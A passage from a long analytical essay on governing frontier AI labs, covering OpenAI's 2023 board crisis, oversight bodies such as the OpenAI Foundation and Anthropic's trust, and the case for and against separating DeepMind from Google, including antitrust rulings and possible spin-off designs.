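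Altman was back within five days. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board. The new board hired a law firm, which later found that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products.

The threat to leave worked because the staff could carry on elsewhere. OpenAI's employees would have joined a company with plenty of chips and a licence to much of what they had built, whereas DeepMind's founders would have had to leave their models behind. OpenAI's directors would have kept control of the legal entity, but it would soon have had few staff.

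The board also made its position worse by offering only a vague complaint about candour, which gave employees no reason to give up a great deal of money. If it had given a detailed explanation and had a successor who had agreed to serve, it might have kept enough of the staff to survive. It might still have lost, since Altman was popular and the shares were valuable.

### The Foundation and the trust

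The OpenAI Foundation has inherited the old board's control of the company. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, the Foundation's safety and security committee also gained the power to halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk limits would permit it. The committee's chairman sits on the Foundation's board but may attend the company's board meetings only as an observer. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.

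That duty is much stronger than the balancing that a public benefit corporation normally requires. But the two boards overlap, so directors who have approved a plan for the company may be slow to object to it when they meet as the Foundation's board.

By the end of September 2026, OpenAI had said it was scrapping its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of security problems, as Mills mentions. If managers made that choice themselves, they deserve credit, but the decision doesn't show whether the committee could have forced them to.

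Anthropic's trust works more slowly. The company chose the first trustees in 2023, and the trustees now choose their successors. They can't order Anthropic to withhold a model, so they would have to elect directors who were willing to withhold it or to replace a chief executive who refused. The trust elected its first director in 2024 and another, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, in 2025. The trust and the founders have not fought publicly, so it is unclear who would win. If Mowshowitz has read the company's filing correctly, the founders and employees may be able to overrule the trust together.

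The trustees own no shares, so they would lose no money if Anthropic's value fell. Most of OpenAI's directors in 2023 owned no shares either. Their problem was that nearly everyone whose cooperation they needed owned shares.

### Can a legal structure bind a leader?

Supporters of such bodies reason like this:

1. Leaders whose wealth, reputation or power depends on a lab's success will tend to press on when stopping would be better for everyone else.
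2. Directors or trustees with no stake in that success have less reason to press on.
3. A legal structure can give those people powers that the leaders cannot take away.

Therefore a lab that might build AGI should place final authority in such a body.

Hassabis, who had once proposed a board with independent members for DeepMind, came to doubt the third step. He thought a board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch". OpenAI's experience in 2023 supports him, because the directors had real powers and still gave way in less than a week. The health panel and the advisory council are weaker evidence because they had no legal powers. They show only that a company can easily get rid of advisers.

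The law did constrain OpenAI's leaders in 2025, when they left the non-profit in control after talks with two attorneys general. Employees could not force those officials to back down by threatening to resign, and investors could not replace them. A legal structure seems to bind leaders better when someone outside the company can enforce it.

Hassabis's objection also applies to the personal influence he preferred, since that influence did not keep the ban on weapons work in place. A board that fails in a crisis can still be useful beforehand, because managers who expect awkward questions have a reason to prepare better answers.

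The type of power matters too. OpenAI's directors used their most drastic power in 2023 when they fired the chief executive, and employees had to choose between the board and a leader they liked. Few engineers would resign because a committee delayed one model for three months, and Microsoft could not have hired 700 people by offering to release a model a little sooner. The pressure on a committee would grow with the sales at stake, so it would do well to use its power first on a minor release, when a delay would cost the company little.

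## Would separation make AI development safer?

A safety committee can hold back one lab's model, but competitors keep working, and a delay hurts the lab more the closer they are. Some people who worry about AI therefore look for ways to slow all the labs. After Google merged its two AI groups in 2023, a post on online forums they use proposed that regulators consider separating DeepMind from Google, with or without Google's consent.

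### The case for a compulsory break-up

Much of the post concerned Google's taxes, its record on privacy and its dominance of AI research. Some readers took it mainly as a plan for making AI less dangerous, and on that reading the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Google's money, chips and products let DeepMind build more powerful models sooner than it could alone.
2. Competitors speed up to keep pace, which leaves every lab less time to make its models safe.
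3. Outside Google, DeepMind would have less to spend and no parent company pressing it to turn each advance into a product.
4. Regulators can undo a merger years after the companies complete it.

Therefore regulators should separate DeepMind from Google.

In support of the fourth premise, the post noted that no competition authority had examined Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind. Merger rules looked mostly at a company's sales, and DeepMind had hardly any. The post also cited two companies that Facebook had bought and later gave up. British regulators made it sell Giphy, a library of animated images, and it chose to spin off Kustomer, which makes customer-service software. Neither is much like DeepMind, because Facebook's main products worked well without them.

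### What the economists wrote

The post cites two economics papers, and neither goes as far as the post does. In *Scrambled Eggs and Paralyzed Policy*, Kwoka and Valletti argue that authorities can break up companies, a task sceptics compare to unscrambling eggs. Companies routinely sell or spin off parts of their own business. In the 1990s, 86 of America's largest companies made 2,307 acquisitions and 1,611 such divestitures. According to a consultants' study cited in the paper, a large divestiture typically takes 12 to 18 months and costs about 1% of revenue. Kwoka and Valletti knew of no case in which authorities had tried to break up a dominant company and found that they could not.

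Kwoka and Valletti (2021) mention DeepMind only in an appendix table of businesses that Google had bought or built and might be able to part with. They state that the table is "not a set of recommendations", and they did not study whether Google's ownership of DeepMind harms competition. The paper also predates DeepMind's merger with Google Brain. In *Confronting Consummated Mergers*, Kwoka and Valletti (2026) acknowledge that authorities discover many harmful mergers only after completion, when the damage is hard to repair.

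Their advice for businesses that have grown together is to make the parent give up enough assets to create "a viable firm of comparable competitive force". For DeepMind, that would probably mean taking Gemini, many former Brain researchers and a long-term claim on Google's chips. A regulator who followed this advice would be trying to make DeepMind a strong competitor, whereas the safety argument depends on separation making it slower.

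Vipra and Korinek (2023) conclude in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that competition and concentration both carry safety risks. Labs in close competition may skimp on safety research and release models before anyone has built safeguards. In that case, a monopoly held by a responsible developer would be better than "breakneck competition", and governments would find a few labs easier to monitor than many. But a few dominant companies can use their profits to buy chips and hire researchers, and so reach dangerous capabilities sooner. They also have more money to lobby against safety rules.

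Vipra and Korinek recommend keeping the market open to newcomers while regulating the leading labs somewhat like electricity companies. They treat break-ups as a last resort and list several forms. One would stop investors in frontier labs from also investing in computing power or search, which would rule out Google's present structure. Another would bar companies that do certain kinds of AI research from using that research commercially. This ban might slow a race more than a change of owner would, because it would remove much of the reward for winning, but it would also remove most of the money for research.

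*Concentrating Intelligence*, a later paper by Korinek and Vipra, puts more weight on the danger that control of very capable AI could give a few companies unprecedented power. That is a good reason to worry about Google owning a leading lab, but it is a different worry from the race, because a break-up could spread power more widely and still make the race faster.

### Advertising money and patience

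The main objection to the proposal is that DeepMind might race harder outside Google. While Google's advertising profits fund it, the lab can improve search a little each year, publish some impressive science and otherwise take its time. If regulators separated it from Google, it would have to find customers quickly. One critic added that Google had never been good at launching military or business tools, which are among the riskier uses of AI. That was a fair point in 2023, but it is much less convincing now.

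Both sides can agree that DeepMind would have less money after a break-up and a greater need to earn it. They disagree about which of these affects a lab's pace more.

Suppose a stand-alone lab and a lab owned by a large company each consider delaying a model by three months for extra safety tests, and the delay would cost each $3 billion in sales. (These figures are invented.) The stand-alone lab would go from a quarterly profit of $1 billion to a loss of $2 billion, and its investors would want an explanation. The other lab's parent company would see its quarterly profit fall from $30 billion to $27 billion. On these numbers, the corporate lab can much more easily afford to wait.

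Now suppose the delay also adds one percentage point to the chance that a competitor's AI ruins the parent's main business, which is worth $2 trillion. The expected loss is $20 billion, nearly seven times the lost sales, so the parent's wealth gives it a reason to hurry. The reply therefore works only if falling behind in AI would not seriously threaten the parent's main business.

Google's behaviour fits this fairly well. It had a capable chatbot in 2021 but didn't release it to the public while its search business looked safe. Google was just as rich after ChatGPT appeared, but it then declared a "code red" over the threat to search, as Nolan recounts, and rushed to release Bard.

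It is less clear whether the threat is still serious. If Micah Hill-Smith is right that Google can do well without the best model, Google has some room to be patient, though the long hours at DeepMind suggest that its staff do not feel they can wait. A separated DeepMind would have computing bills like Anthropic's and the same need for fast growth, and Google would still fear for its search business.

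### One competitor or two

The case for a break-up also depends on what Google would do next. It would still have its chips, its data, billions of users and strong reasons to want a frontier model. It could license one from DeepMind, rely on Anthropic, in which it holds a large stake, or build another lab, which would leave two competitors where there had been one.

A licence would avoid that for a while, but Google would depend on an outside company for the technology at the centre of its products. It refused to accept that position when DeepMind's founders asked for independence, and it is unlikely to be more willing now. A regulator could forbid Google to build its own models, though Microsoft and Meta would presumably remain free to build theirs.

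Defenders of the proposal answered that large technology companies push their labs to race, and that independent labs such as DeepMind and OpenAI would agree on limits more readily than Google and Microsoft would. This argument has some merit because researchers at different labs often know one another and share the same fears. But when OpenAI offered to cooperate around 2019, Hassabis preferred to continue alone.

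A break-up could also make agreements between labs harder to reach. Competition regulators treat many agreements between rivals with suspicion, and a joint promise to release models more slowly can look like a plan to restrict supply. Executives who had just seen a regulator break up a company would be nervous about discussing such a promise with competitors. A government that wanted the labs to coordinate would do better to give them explicit legal permission, which it could do without changing who owns them.

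A break-up could also come too late. The United States sued Google over search in October 2020 and obtained a final judgment in December 2025. If a case about DeepMind took as long, the dangerous period, when the break-up was supposed to slow development, could be over before the judge ruled.

### What the safety ratings show

If a parent company makes a lab less careful, corporate labs should have worse safety practices than stand-alone ones. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their safety work. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. In July 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated companies' risk management. It gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI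 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

Stand-alone labs took the top two places in both ratings, which is some evidence for separation. But xAI also had no parent company at the time, and it did worse than Google in both. Anthropic and xAI, both stand-alone, were further apart than OpenAI and Google in both ratings, so ownership cannot be the only thing that matters. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted a more cautious lab, and they are probably a bigger reason for its good marks than the lack of a parent.

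The ratings depend mostly on what companies publish, so a company can score well with a thorough policy that it follows loosely, or badly because it never describes its careful work. The grades also reflect the assessors' priorities, and the Future of Life Institute has firm opinions about what matters. Anthropic came first in both ratings, yet a year later METR concluded that the company's public risk report had understated how fast AI was speeding up its research. METR used private evidence that the assessors could not have seen. Both ratings are also from 2025, before the Pentagon agreements and the reorganisation of DeepMind.

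### Safety reports and outside checks

Companies' records on safety reports are similarly mixed. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before its model card was ready, but in the same spring OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 that July and didn't publish its model card until August. Anthropic has been the most consistent of the leading labs in publishing a long report with each major model.

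All three leading labs have let outsiders test their models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. When Google launched Gemini 3 that November, it said that Britain's AI Security Institute had had early access and that specialist firms, including Apollo Research, had assessed the model. METR's examination of Anthropic in 2026, which included unreleased models, was much more thorough. All of this testing was voluntary, and the founders of a stand-alone lab could refuse it just as a parent company could.

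Giving up a product is more credible evidence of a lab's caution than publishing a policy. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because of security problems, even though it needed the revenue more than Google would have. Google also abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro that year, but because the model had fallen short of its coding goals, the decision is weak evidence of caution. However, Google first released Gemini 4 only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. These cases count against the idea that a stand-alone lab can never afford to stop, but they are too few to show that such labs stop more often.

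### The Pentagon agreements

Promises about how customers may use a model give a more direct test, because three leading labs received similar requests from the same customer. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a military contract for analysing drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Employees protested again when Google opened Gemini to the Pentagon's classified networks in April 2026.

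More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider because they were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, called the limits in the contract "meaningless weasel words" and wrote that he was ashamed of the lab's decision. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, argued against the deal inside the company for months and tried to win over Jeff Dean. He resigned in June, citing the deal as the trigger.

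In May some of DeepMind's London staff began a union campaign, which Nolan describes as the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. By August the two sides were arguing about which employees the union would cover. Google said it would negotiate in good faith.

Even a successful union might not get what these employees want. If a British employer refuses to recognise a union, the union can apply for compulsory recognition, but the employer then has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, not military contracts. The union could still give staff a safer way to object, and a strike by people every competitor wants to hire would be awkward for Google.

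OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (by then owned by SpaceX) signed similar agreements. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

So a lab without a parent company can refuse, but it may also agree. The companies with large businesses outside AI all signed, perhaps because a government has more ways to press a company that sells it many things. Google and Amazon sell cloud computing to the government, and SpaceX launches its satellites. If the Pentagon put a similar label on Google, the damage could spread well beyond Gemini.

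That is a modest point in favour of separation, since DeepMind's leaders could refuse a contract without risking Google's others. But they would still be risking their own lab's income, and they might agree with the Pentagon. OpenAI's leaders signed even though they had no parent company to consider.

Separation might give employees more influence. Alphabet has roughly 190,000 employees, so the people who signed the letter were about 0.3% of the workforce. At OpenAI in 2023, more than 90% of the staff signed the letter that brought Altman back. DeepMind's researchers would be a much larger share of a separate company, and its managers could not ignore them so easily. But they would not always use that influence to make the company more cautious, since OpenAI's staff used theirs to defeat the board that was supposed to restrain the company.

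### What American courts have ordered

The American case closest to these questions concerns Google's search monopoly. In August 2024 a federal court in Washington found that Google had maintained the monopoly illegally, mainly through contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers. The Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies as part of the remedy. By March 2025 the department and 38 state attorneys general had dropped that proposal, though they still wanted Google to sell the Chrome browser (Godoy 2025, *US drops bid to make Google sell AI investments in antitrust case*).

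One of the objections to making Google sell its stake in Anthropic came from Anthropic, a lab the sale was supposed to free. GZERO Media's *The Justice Department ends its attempt to make Google sell its AI* reports that Google had invested $3 billion for about 10% of the company, and identifies Anthropic as the company that objected. The law firm Mintz (2025) describes a filing in which an AI company told the court that a forced sale would lower its market value, make it harder to stay competitive "in the tight race at the AI frontier", and benefit its much larger rivals. The argument was self-interested but reasonable, and it shows how a remedy against one powerful company can weaken a smaller competitor.

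The department then asked only for advance notice of Google's AI investments. The court refused that too, along with the sale of Chrome and Android and a ban on Google favouring its own AI products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). It chose rules about Google's conduct instead. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025):

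- Google may not make a phone manufacturer install Gemini in order to get Google's app store.
- It may not pay a manufacturer or a wireless carrier to keep out a competitor's AI product.
- Any deal that pays for the placement of its AI products must end within a year.
- It must supply some of its search data at marginal cost to approved competitors, who may use the data to serve people through their own AI products.

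AI companies had played little part in the original case. Judge Amit Mehta included them because chatbots had since become a threat to search engines, and he wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that Google must not extend its dominance in search to AI. The rules cover only products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics, so they apply to the Gemini app but not to a system like AlphaFold. They do not require Google to share its trained language models, nor do they limit how powerful a model DeepMind may build.

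Kwoka and Valletti would expect rules like these to work poorly. An earlier order gave Microsoft three years to document how its server software communicates with desktop computers. The government accepted the work as substantially complete nine and a half years after the order, with hundreds of technical problems unsolved. The judgment against Google at least provides for a committee of five experts who may inspect the company's source code and interview its staff. That committee is a useful model for safety inspectors, although its job is to protect competition.

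### How far a court is from separating DeepMind

A court would find it hard to justify separating DeepMind from Google on the basis of this case. Judges order break-ups only with great caution, and they look for a strong causal link between the illegal conduct and the monopoly. The court in this case was not satisfied that Google's contracts justified forcing it to sell Chrome, and it called such a sale "incredibly messy and highly risky" because the browser relies heavily on Google's systems and engineers. DeepMind relies on them at least as much. Courts are somewhat more open to break-ups when a company built its monopoly by buying others, but Google dominated search long before it bought DeepMind.

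The government could bring a new case about AI itself, but it would have to show that Google had monopolised AI or that the 2014 purchase had harmed competition. In August 2026 Google's best released model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on Artificial Analysis's index. Gemini 4 has since improved Google's position, but several strong competitors remain, which would make a monopoly hard to prove. The safety argument would not help in court either, because American competition law has no rule against developing a technology too fast.

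Other attempts to break up large technology companies have also failed. In 2026 a federal judge in Virginia declined to split Google's advertising technology business, and Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts no wins and three losses for American agencies in such efforts. The Justice Department welcomed the limits the judge imposed instead and did not rule out an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

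Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in November 2024 that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation, and in March 2025 it decided the same about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. In both cases it thought the larger company had too little control over the lab. Google controls DeepMind completely, so that reasoning would not apply, but a British regulator would still need a legal route to reopen a purchase from 2014.

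Congress could also require separation through legislation. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act, a bill from the 2021–22 session that did not become law, would have barred the largest platforms from owning businesses that gave them a conflict of interest, without requiring the government to prove harm in each case. Whether a similar law would apply to DeepMind would depend on how it defined a conflict of interest, but DeepMind would be an obvious candidate because its models answer questions inside Google's own search engine.

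Google filed its notice of appeal in the search case on 16 January 2026, PPC Land (2026) reported, and the government has appealed too. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The government wants the higher court to stop Google from sharing its search revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). That would make it harder for Google to pay for placement on other companies' phones, but DeepMind would still belong to Alphabet.

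## What a separated DeepMind could look like

No court is close to ordering a separation, so Alphabet would probably have to agree to one. Alphabet and DeepMind would then have to settle who gets the staff, patents, trained models, chips and data, and who pays for the research afterwards.

### What would have to be divided

In theory, staff would be the easiest to move. If Alphabet sold or gave away the shares of DeepMind's British company, that company's employees would keep the same employer. If Alphabet moved a team from one British company to another, employment law would normally transfer their contracts on the same terms, including the non-disparagement clause unless somebody removed it. Researchers in California would need new offers, and some would take a competitor's instead. Alphabet and the lab would also have to decide whether to move the former Brain researchers, who had worked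 for Google all along.

Unlike a factory, a trained model can be copied. Google and DeepMind could each keep a full copy of Gemini and a licence to all the existing patents. But the copies would be out of date within a year, and it would be harder to decide who builds the next Gemini.

That question hardly arose in 2017. At the time, the lab supplied Google with a few self-contained improvements that a contract could have listed, such as a more natural voice for its digital assistant. Gemini now writes the AI answers in Google's search results and runs its own app. Hassabis called the lab "the AI engine room of Google" in August. Google's engineers adjust the model and the products together, and use what they learn from the products to fix the model. That kind of daily cooperation is harder to describe in a contract than a finished model.

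DeepMind would also need a firm claim on Google's chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, criticises Google for selling "enormous amounts of compute to Gemini's fiercest competitors" on long contracts, with no hope of getting it back for DeepMind. A separated lab would have to wait behind those customers. But the contracts are also an argument for leaving, because they can give an outside customer a stronger claim on Google's chips than Google's own lab has. DeepMind would do well to sign one before it left.

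Data would be harder to share than chips. Google's rights to YouTube videos come from its terms with the people who upload them, and privacy law limits what it may do with users' Gemini conversations. Google might not be allowed to pass either to a separate company.

### Discovery Loop

Two cases show parts of such a division. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le left Google to found Discovery Loop, with Alphabet as an investor and cloud supplier. According to PYMNTS's *Google's Longtime AI Strategist Leaving to Launch Own Company*, Dean told the Wall Street Journal that the four had been talking about the idea and "got excited". His more substantial reason was to be free of public shareholders.

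The founders want to automate the cycle in which researchers choose an experiment, run it, study the result and use it to choose the next one. They are starting with research on machine learning. In a launch thread reproduced by Jacobs, in *Radical Reads*, Dean said the company would be its own first customer. (Jacobs is a co-founder of Radical Ventures, which helped lead the investment.)

In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced on 2 December that the company had raised $1.2 billion from Alphabet, venture capital firms and more than 200 individuals, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. The company had 43 staff and had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops. Dean also wrote that its staff were at least ten times as productive as people the team had seen elsewhere, but didn't explain how he had measured that.

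Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion seed round would cover about eleven days of Anthropic's compute, so the company cannot yet compete in training the largest models. It did not disclose its valuation (*Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round*, 2026), so outsiders can't work out how much of it Alphabet owns.

Within days of the launch, the team had begun replacing the software it left behind at Google, including systems for storing code and allocating chips. That is encouraging for anyone planning a separation, but Dean and Ghemawat designed some of Google's original systems and had no work in progress to interrupt. DeepMind would have to move a large staff and their unfinished models.

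Dean has announced no publication policy. He wrote in December that Discovery Loop had begun sharing early results with a small group of companies, which is closer to finding customers than to publishing. Discovery Loop's stated aim, to bring the benefits of science and technology to the world faster, would allow either. Dean spent years defending open research at Google, but the Washington Post reported that in February 2023 he told Google's researchers to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products. It is unclear whether he disliked that rule or thinks it sensible for any company in a race.

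Discovery Loop shows that Alphabet will help people leave when they take no models with them and Alphabet gets a stake and a cloud customer in return. But Alphabet would give up far more if it let DeepMind take Gemini.

### Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic Labs is the better test of what happens to the research, because it grew out of a working DeepMind project. Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) reports that Alphabet formed it from DeepMind in 2021 to make a business out of AlphaFold. Hassabis ran both companies until August 2026. That made cooperation easy, and Fortune (2024) reported that researchers from the two published AlphaFold 3 together. It also meant that nobody at the top of DeepMind could judge the release of the AlphaFold 3 code without an interest in the drug business.

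In its first few years, Isomorphic got its money from Alphabet and from contracts with drug companies. In 2024 it signed deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis worth nearly $3 billion, according to *Alphabet spinoff Isomorphic Labs reportedly raising funding at up to $50B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The two companies paid only $82.5 million upfront, and the rest depends on how the drugs progress.

Isomorphic then raised $7.7 billion in three rounds. It took its first outside money, $600 million, in April 2025, in a round led by the investment firm Thrive Capital (Nolan (2025), *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI*). It raised another $2.1 billion in May 2026, partly from the British government's AI fund and state investors in Abu Dhabi and Singapore. In November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a further $5 billion, with "continued significant investment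 from Alphabet". Deutscher cites a Bloomberg report that the company had been seeking a valuation of $40 billion to $50 billion. So a unit can attract a lot of outside money without leaving its parent, at least when investors can see what it will sell.

Isomorphic has yet to show that it can make medicines. In May 2026, R&D World counted 17 active drug programmes but no patient who had received one of the company's drugs. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reports that Hassabis had said trials would begin by the end of 2025, and that in January he moved the date to the end of 2026. Quartz reported that he later told Bloomberg he "misspoke" and had meant tests that come before human trials. In the November announcement, he still described the first drugs as heading towards trials. A one-year delay is ordinary in drug development, and five years is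 too soon to call the company a failure.

Isomorphic's science looks strong. In February 2026 the company described IsoDDE, a system that by its own figures predicts how drugs attach to proteins about twice as accurately as AlphaFold. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who is building open versions of AlphaFold, compared the advance to an "AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. "The problem, of course, is that we know nothing of the details," he added. Isomorphic's 27-page report gave other scientists little idea of how to build such a system, and the company's president, Max Jaderberg, said it had no plans to reveal more.

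DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 with its code while Google owned all of DeepMind. Isomorphic, the part of that work with the most outside investors, is now the most secretive. Alphabet created Isomorphic to sell something, so a unit created for basic science might not become as secretive. But the founders of such a unit should expect pressure from investors as soon as a discovery looks valuable. The secrecy may matter less than AlQuraishi fears. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop an open competitor called Boltz-2, thinks others can match IsoDDE using public data.

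### The investor's case for a break-up

Some investors favour separation for financial rather than scientific reasons. In 2025 Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, argued that Alphabet should split up completely. Insider Monkey's *Analyst Explains How Alphabet Stock Can Double* quotes him calling for a "big bang breakup" in which the AI business would become a separate company, with or without the chip business. He estimated that the parts could be worth more than $3.7 trillion, nearly double Alphabet's value at the time.

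In premises:

1. Investors value Alphabet mainly as a search company, at a modest multiple of its profits.
2. Units that make losses or grow quickly would be worth much more if investors could buy them separately.
3. Dividing the company would do little harm to the businesses themselves.

Therefore Alphabet's shareholders would gain from a break-up.

Alphabet's shares were then trading at 16 times annual earnings. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company earns $100 billion a year from advertising and loses $5 billion a year on an AI lab. At 16 times its total profit of $95 billion, the company is worth $1,520 billion, which is $80 billion less than it would be worth without the lab. If investors would pay $250 billion for the lab by itself, the two businesses would be worth $1,850 billion as separate companies, or $330 billion more than they are together.

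In 2025, Siegler guessed in *Alphabet is Literally Worth Less Than the Sum of Its Parts* that DeepMind might fetch $250 billion, though he thought that was probably too low. Invezz (2025) reported that September that Luria's firm valued DeepMind and the chip business together at $900 billion. By December, according to Fortune (2025), Luria thought the chips alone could be worth that much within a few years. These estimates changed so quickly that they are a poor basis for dividing Alphabet.

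The third premise is the most open to attack. Siegler, who used to work for Google's venture capital arm, agreed that Alphabet was undervalued but thought Google would need all its assets to outlive the era of web search. Luria, quoted in *Time For Complete Alphabet Breakup To Boost Google Stock, Says Analyst*, replied that managers worry about lost connections because they want to maximise Alphabet's profit, whereas investors care more about the total value of their shares. That is a fair criticism of managers who like running a large company, but if the connections produce profit, the parts will be worth less without them.

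The loss could come from pricing. Suppose an AI answer costs 1 cent to produce and brings Google 1.3 cents of extra advertising revenue (these numbers are also invented). A single company would produce the answer. A separate DeepMind might charge 1.5 cents to cover its research, and Google would then show an ordinary page of links, leaving both companies worse off. They could avoid this by agreeing on a large yearly fee and a price of 1 cent per answer, but they would have to renegotiate the fee every few years, with Google threatening to build its own model and DeepMind threatening to favour another customer.

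Events have also weakened the first premise. Investors became much keener on Google's AI during 2025, and in January 2026 the undivided company's market value passed $4 trillion, more than Luria had estimated for the parts. A shareholder could still argue that the parts would be worth even more separately today. But investors who bought DeepMind's shares for that reason would not be patient with the lab, because they would want it to earn enough to justify the price they had paid.

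### Five designs compared

A separation could take many forms. The table compares four of them with the alternative of giving DeepMind stronger protection inside Google. Its judgements about staff and failure are necessarily rough.

| Design | Who pays | Who controls it | What it could publish | Would staff stay? | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full spin-off with its own shares | Google as the largest customer, other customers, investors | A board that shareholders elect | About as much as OpenAI or Anthropic | Many would, while the shares rose | It chases revenue like its rivals, or loses Google's custom |
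| Open-ended research leaves, Gemini stays | Investors, Alphabet, research partners | Founders and investors | Most basic science, less once it has something to sell | Scientists probably would; Gemini's engineers would be unaffected | It turns commercial or cannot get enough compute |
| Non-profit on a long grant | Alphabet or donors, in advance | Independent trustees | Nearly everything | Those who value science over shares | Costs outgrow the grant |
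| Internal unit with a protected budget and publishing rights | Alphabet | Alphabet, under rules it has accepted | Most work, after a short fixed delay | Those who want Google's pay and chips | Alphabet changes the rules under pressure |
| Publicly funded international laboratory | Governments | Member states | Most work, unless governments object on security grounds | Few of the most highly paid | It starts late, or politics divides it |

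### A full spin-off

A full spin-off would take Gemini and sell Google a licence to it. Of the five designs, it is the only one that would create an independent lab at the frontier from the first day, and the only one that investors like Luria would support.

Separating DeepMind from Alphabet might still leave the same people in charge. Under American tax law, Alphabet could normally distribute the new company's shares to its own shareholders tax-free only if it gave up at least 80% of them. If the new company copied Alphabet's share classes, Larry Page and Sergey Brin would hold most of the votes in both companies, so they could still control DeepMind even though it no longer answered to Pichai. Preventing this would require different voting rules or a body like Anthropic's trust, and Page and Brin would have to agree to the change.

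Google's first contract with the new lab would matter nearly as much as the votes. If the contract were short, DeepMind would be anxious to please Google, its biggest customer. A ten-year contract would make DeepMind more secure, but Google would want a say over the models in exchange, much as the shipping company had at Alder.

### Moving out the open-ended research

Alphabet would find it easier to spin off DeepMind's science teams if it kept Gemini. A new company could take over work such as fusion, genomics and mathematics, and Alphabet could keep a minority stake. Google would lose little revenue, and the scientists would no longer compete with product teams for chips within the same budget.

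Separation would be difficult because much of DeepMind's science now runs on Gemini. In May 2025 the lab presented AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini to propose changes to a computer program, tests them automatically and builds on the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain small grids of numbers in 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. It also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide, and it shortened Gemini's training by 1%. AlphaEvolve is both open-ended research and product engineering, so both sides would have a good claim to it.

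The new company would therefore need a licence to Gemini, including unreleased versions, which Google would hesitate to give to a company with outside investors. The company could use a competitor's model or an open one instead, but it would lose some of what made DeepMind's scientists unusual. This design also would not change how Google develops Gemini, which is the main concern of people who worry about the dangers of frontier AI.

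### A non-profit with its money in advance

A non-profit that depends on yearly payments from Alphabet would lose its independence at the first serious disagreement. An endowment would be much safer. It would need to be $30 billion for the non-profit to spend $1.5 billion a year, the sum in the 2018 term sheet, while drawing 5% of its capital. Alphabet now spends more than that on capital expenditure every two months, so it could afford the gift if its shareholders allowed it.

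Such a lab could do excellent science on that budget, though it could not train a rival to Gemini. As a charity, it could also make a firmer promise to publish than any company. English charity law treats research as charitable only if the organisation intends to share useful results with the public, and a regulator, the Charity Commission, can investigate trustees who neglect the charity's purpose. A charity may still delay a paper for a good reason, such as a patent application, but it would have no investors who could gain from the delay.

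A separated DeepMind would lose some of its best people because it would have no shares to offer them. If computing costs kept rising, the trustees would eventually have to choose between smaller projects and a commercial partner. OpenAI's leaders faced that choice in 2017, and smaller projects were hard for them to accept because they had promised to build AGI. Trustees with a narrower purpose, such as understanding disease, might find it easier to stay small.

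### Protection inside Google

Alphabet could protect part of DeepMind now, without any split. It could reserve a fixed share of its chips for research that no product team had asked for, and have an outside auditor check that share each year. It could also let researchers publish any paper after sixty days unless a named executive refused in writing, and report the number of refusals.

This would cost far less than a spin-off and would keep scientists close to Gemini and the chips. It would also directly address the complaints about vetting and bureaucracy. Google might even save money if Stern's finding about pay holds for AI researchers.

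After what became of the independent ethics board, DeepMind's staff have little reason to rely on such a promise. Alphabet could strengthen it by writing the right to publish into their employment contracts, which they could enforce in court. Few researchers would sue over a paper, but the risk of a lawsuit might make an executive think harder before blocking its publication. Alphabet also could not remove the right from existing contracts without the employees' consent.

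### A public laboratory

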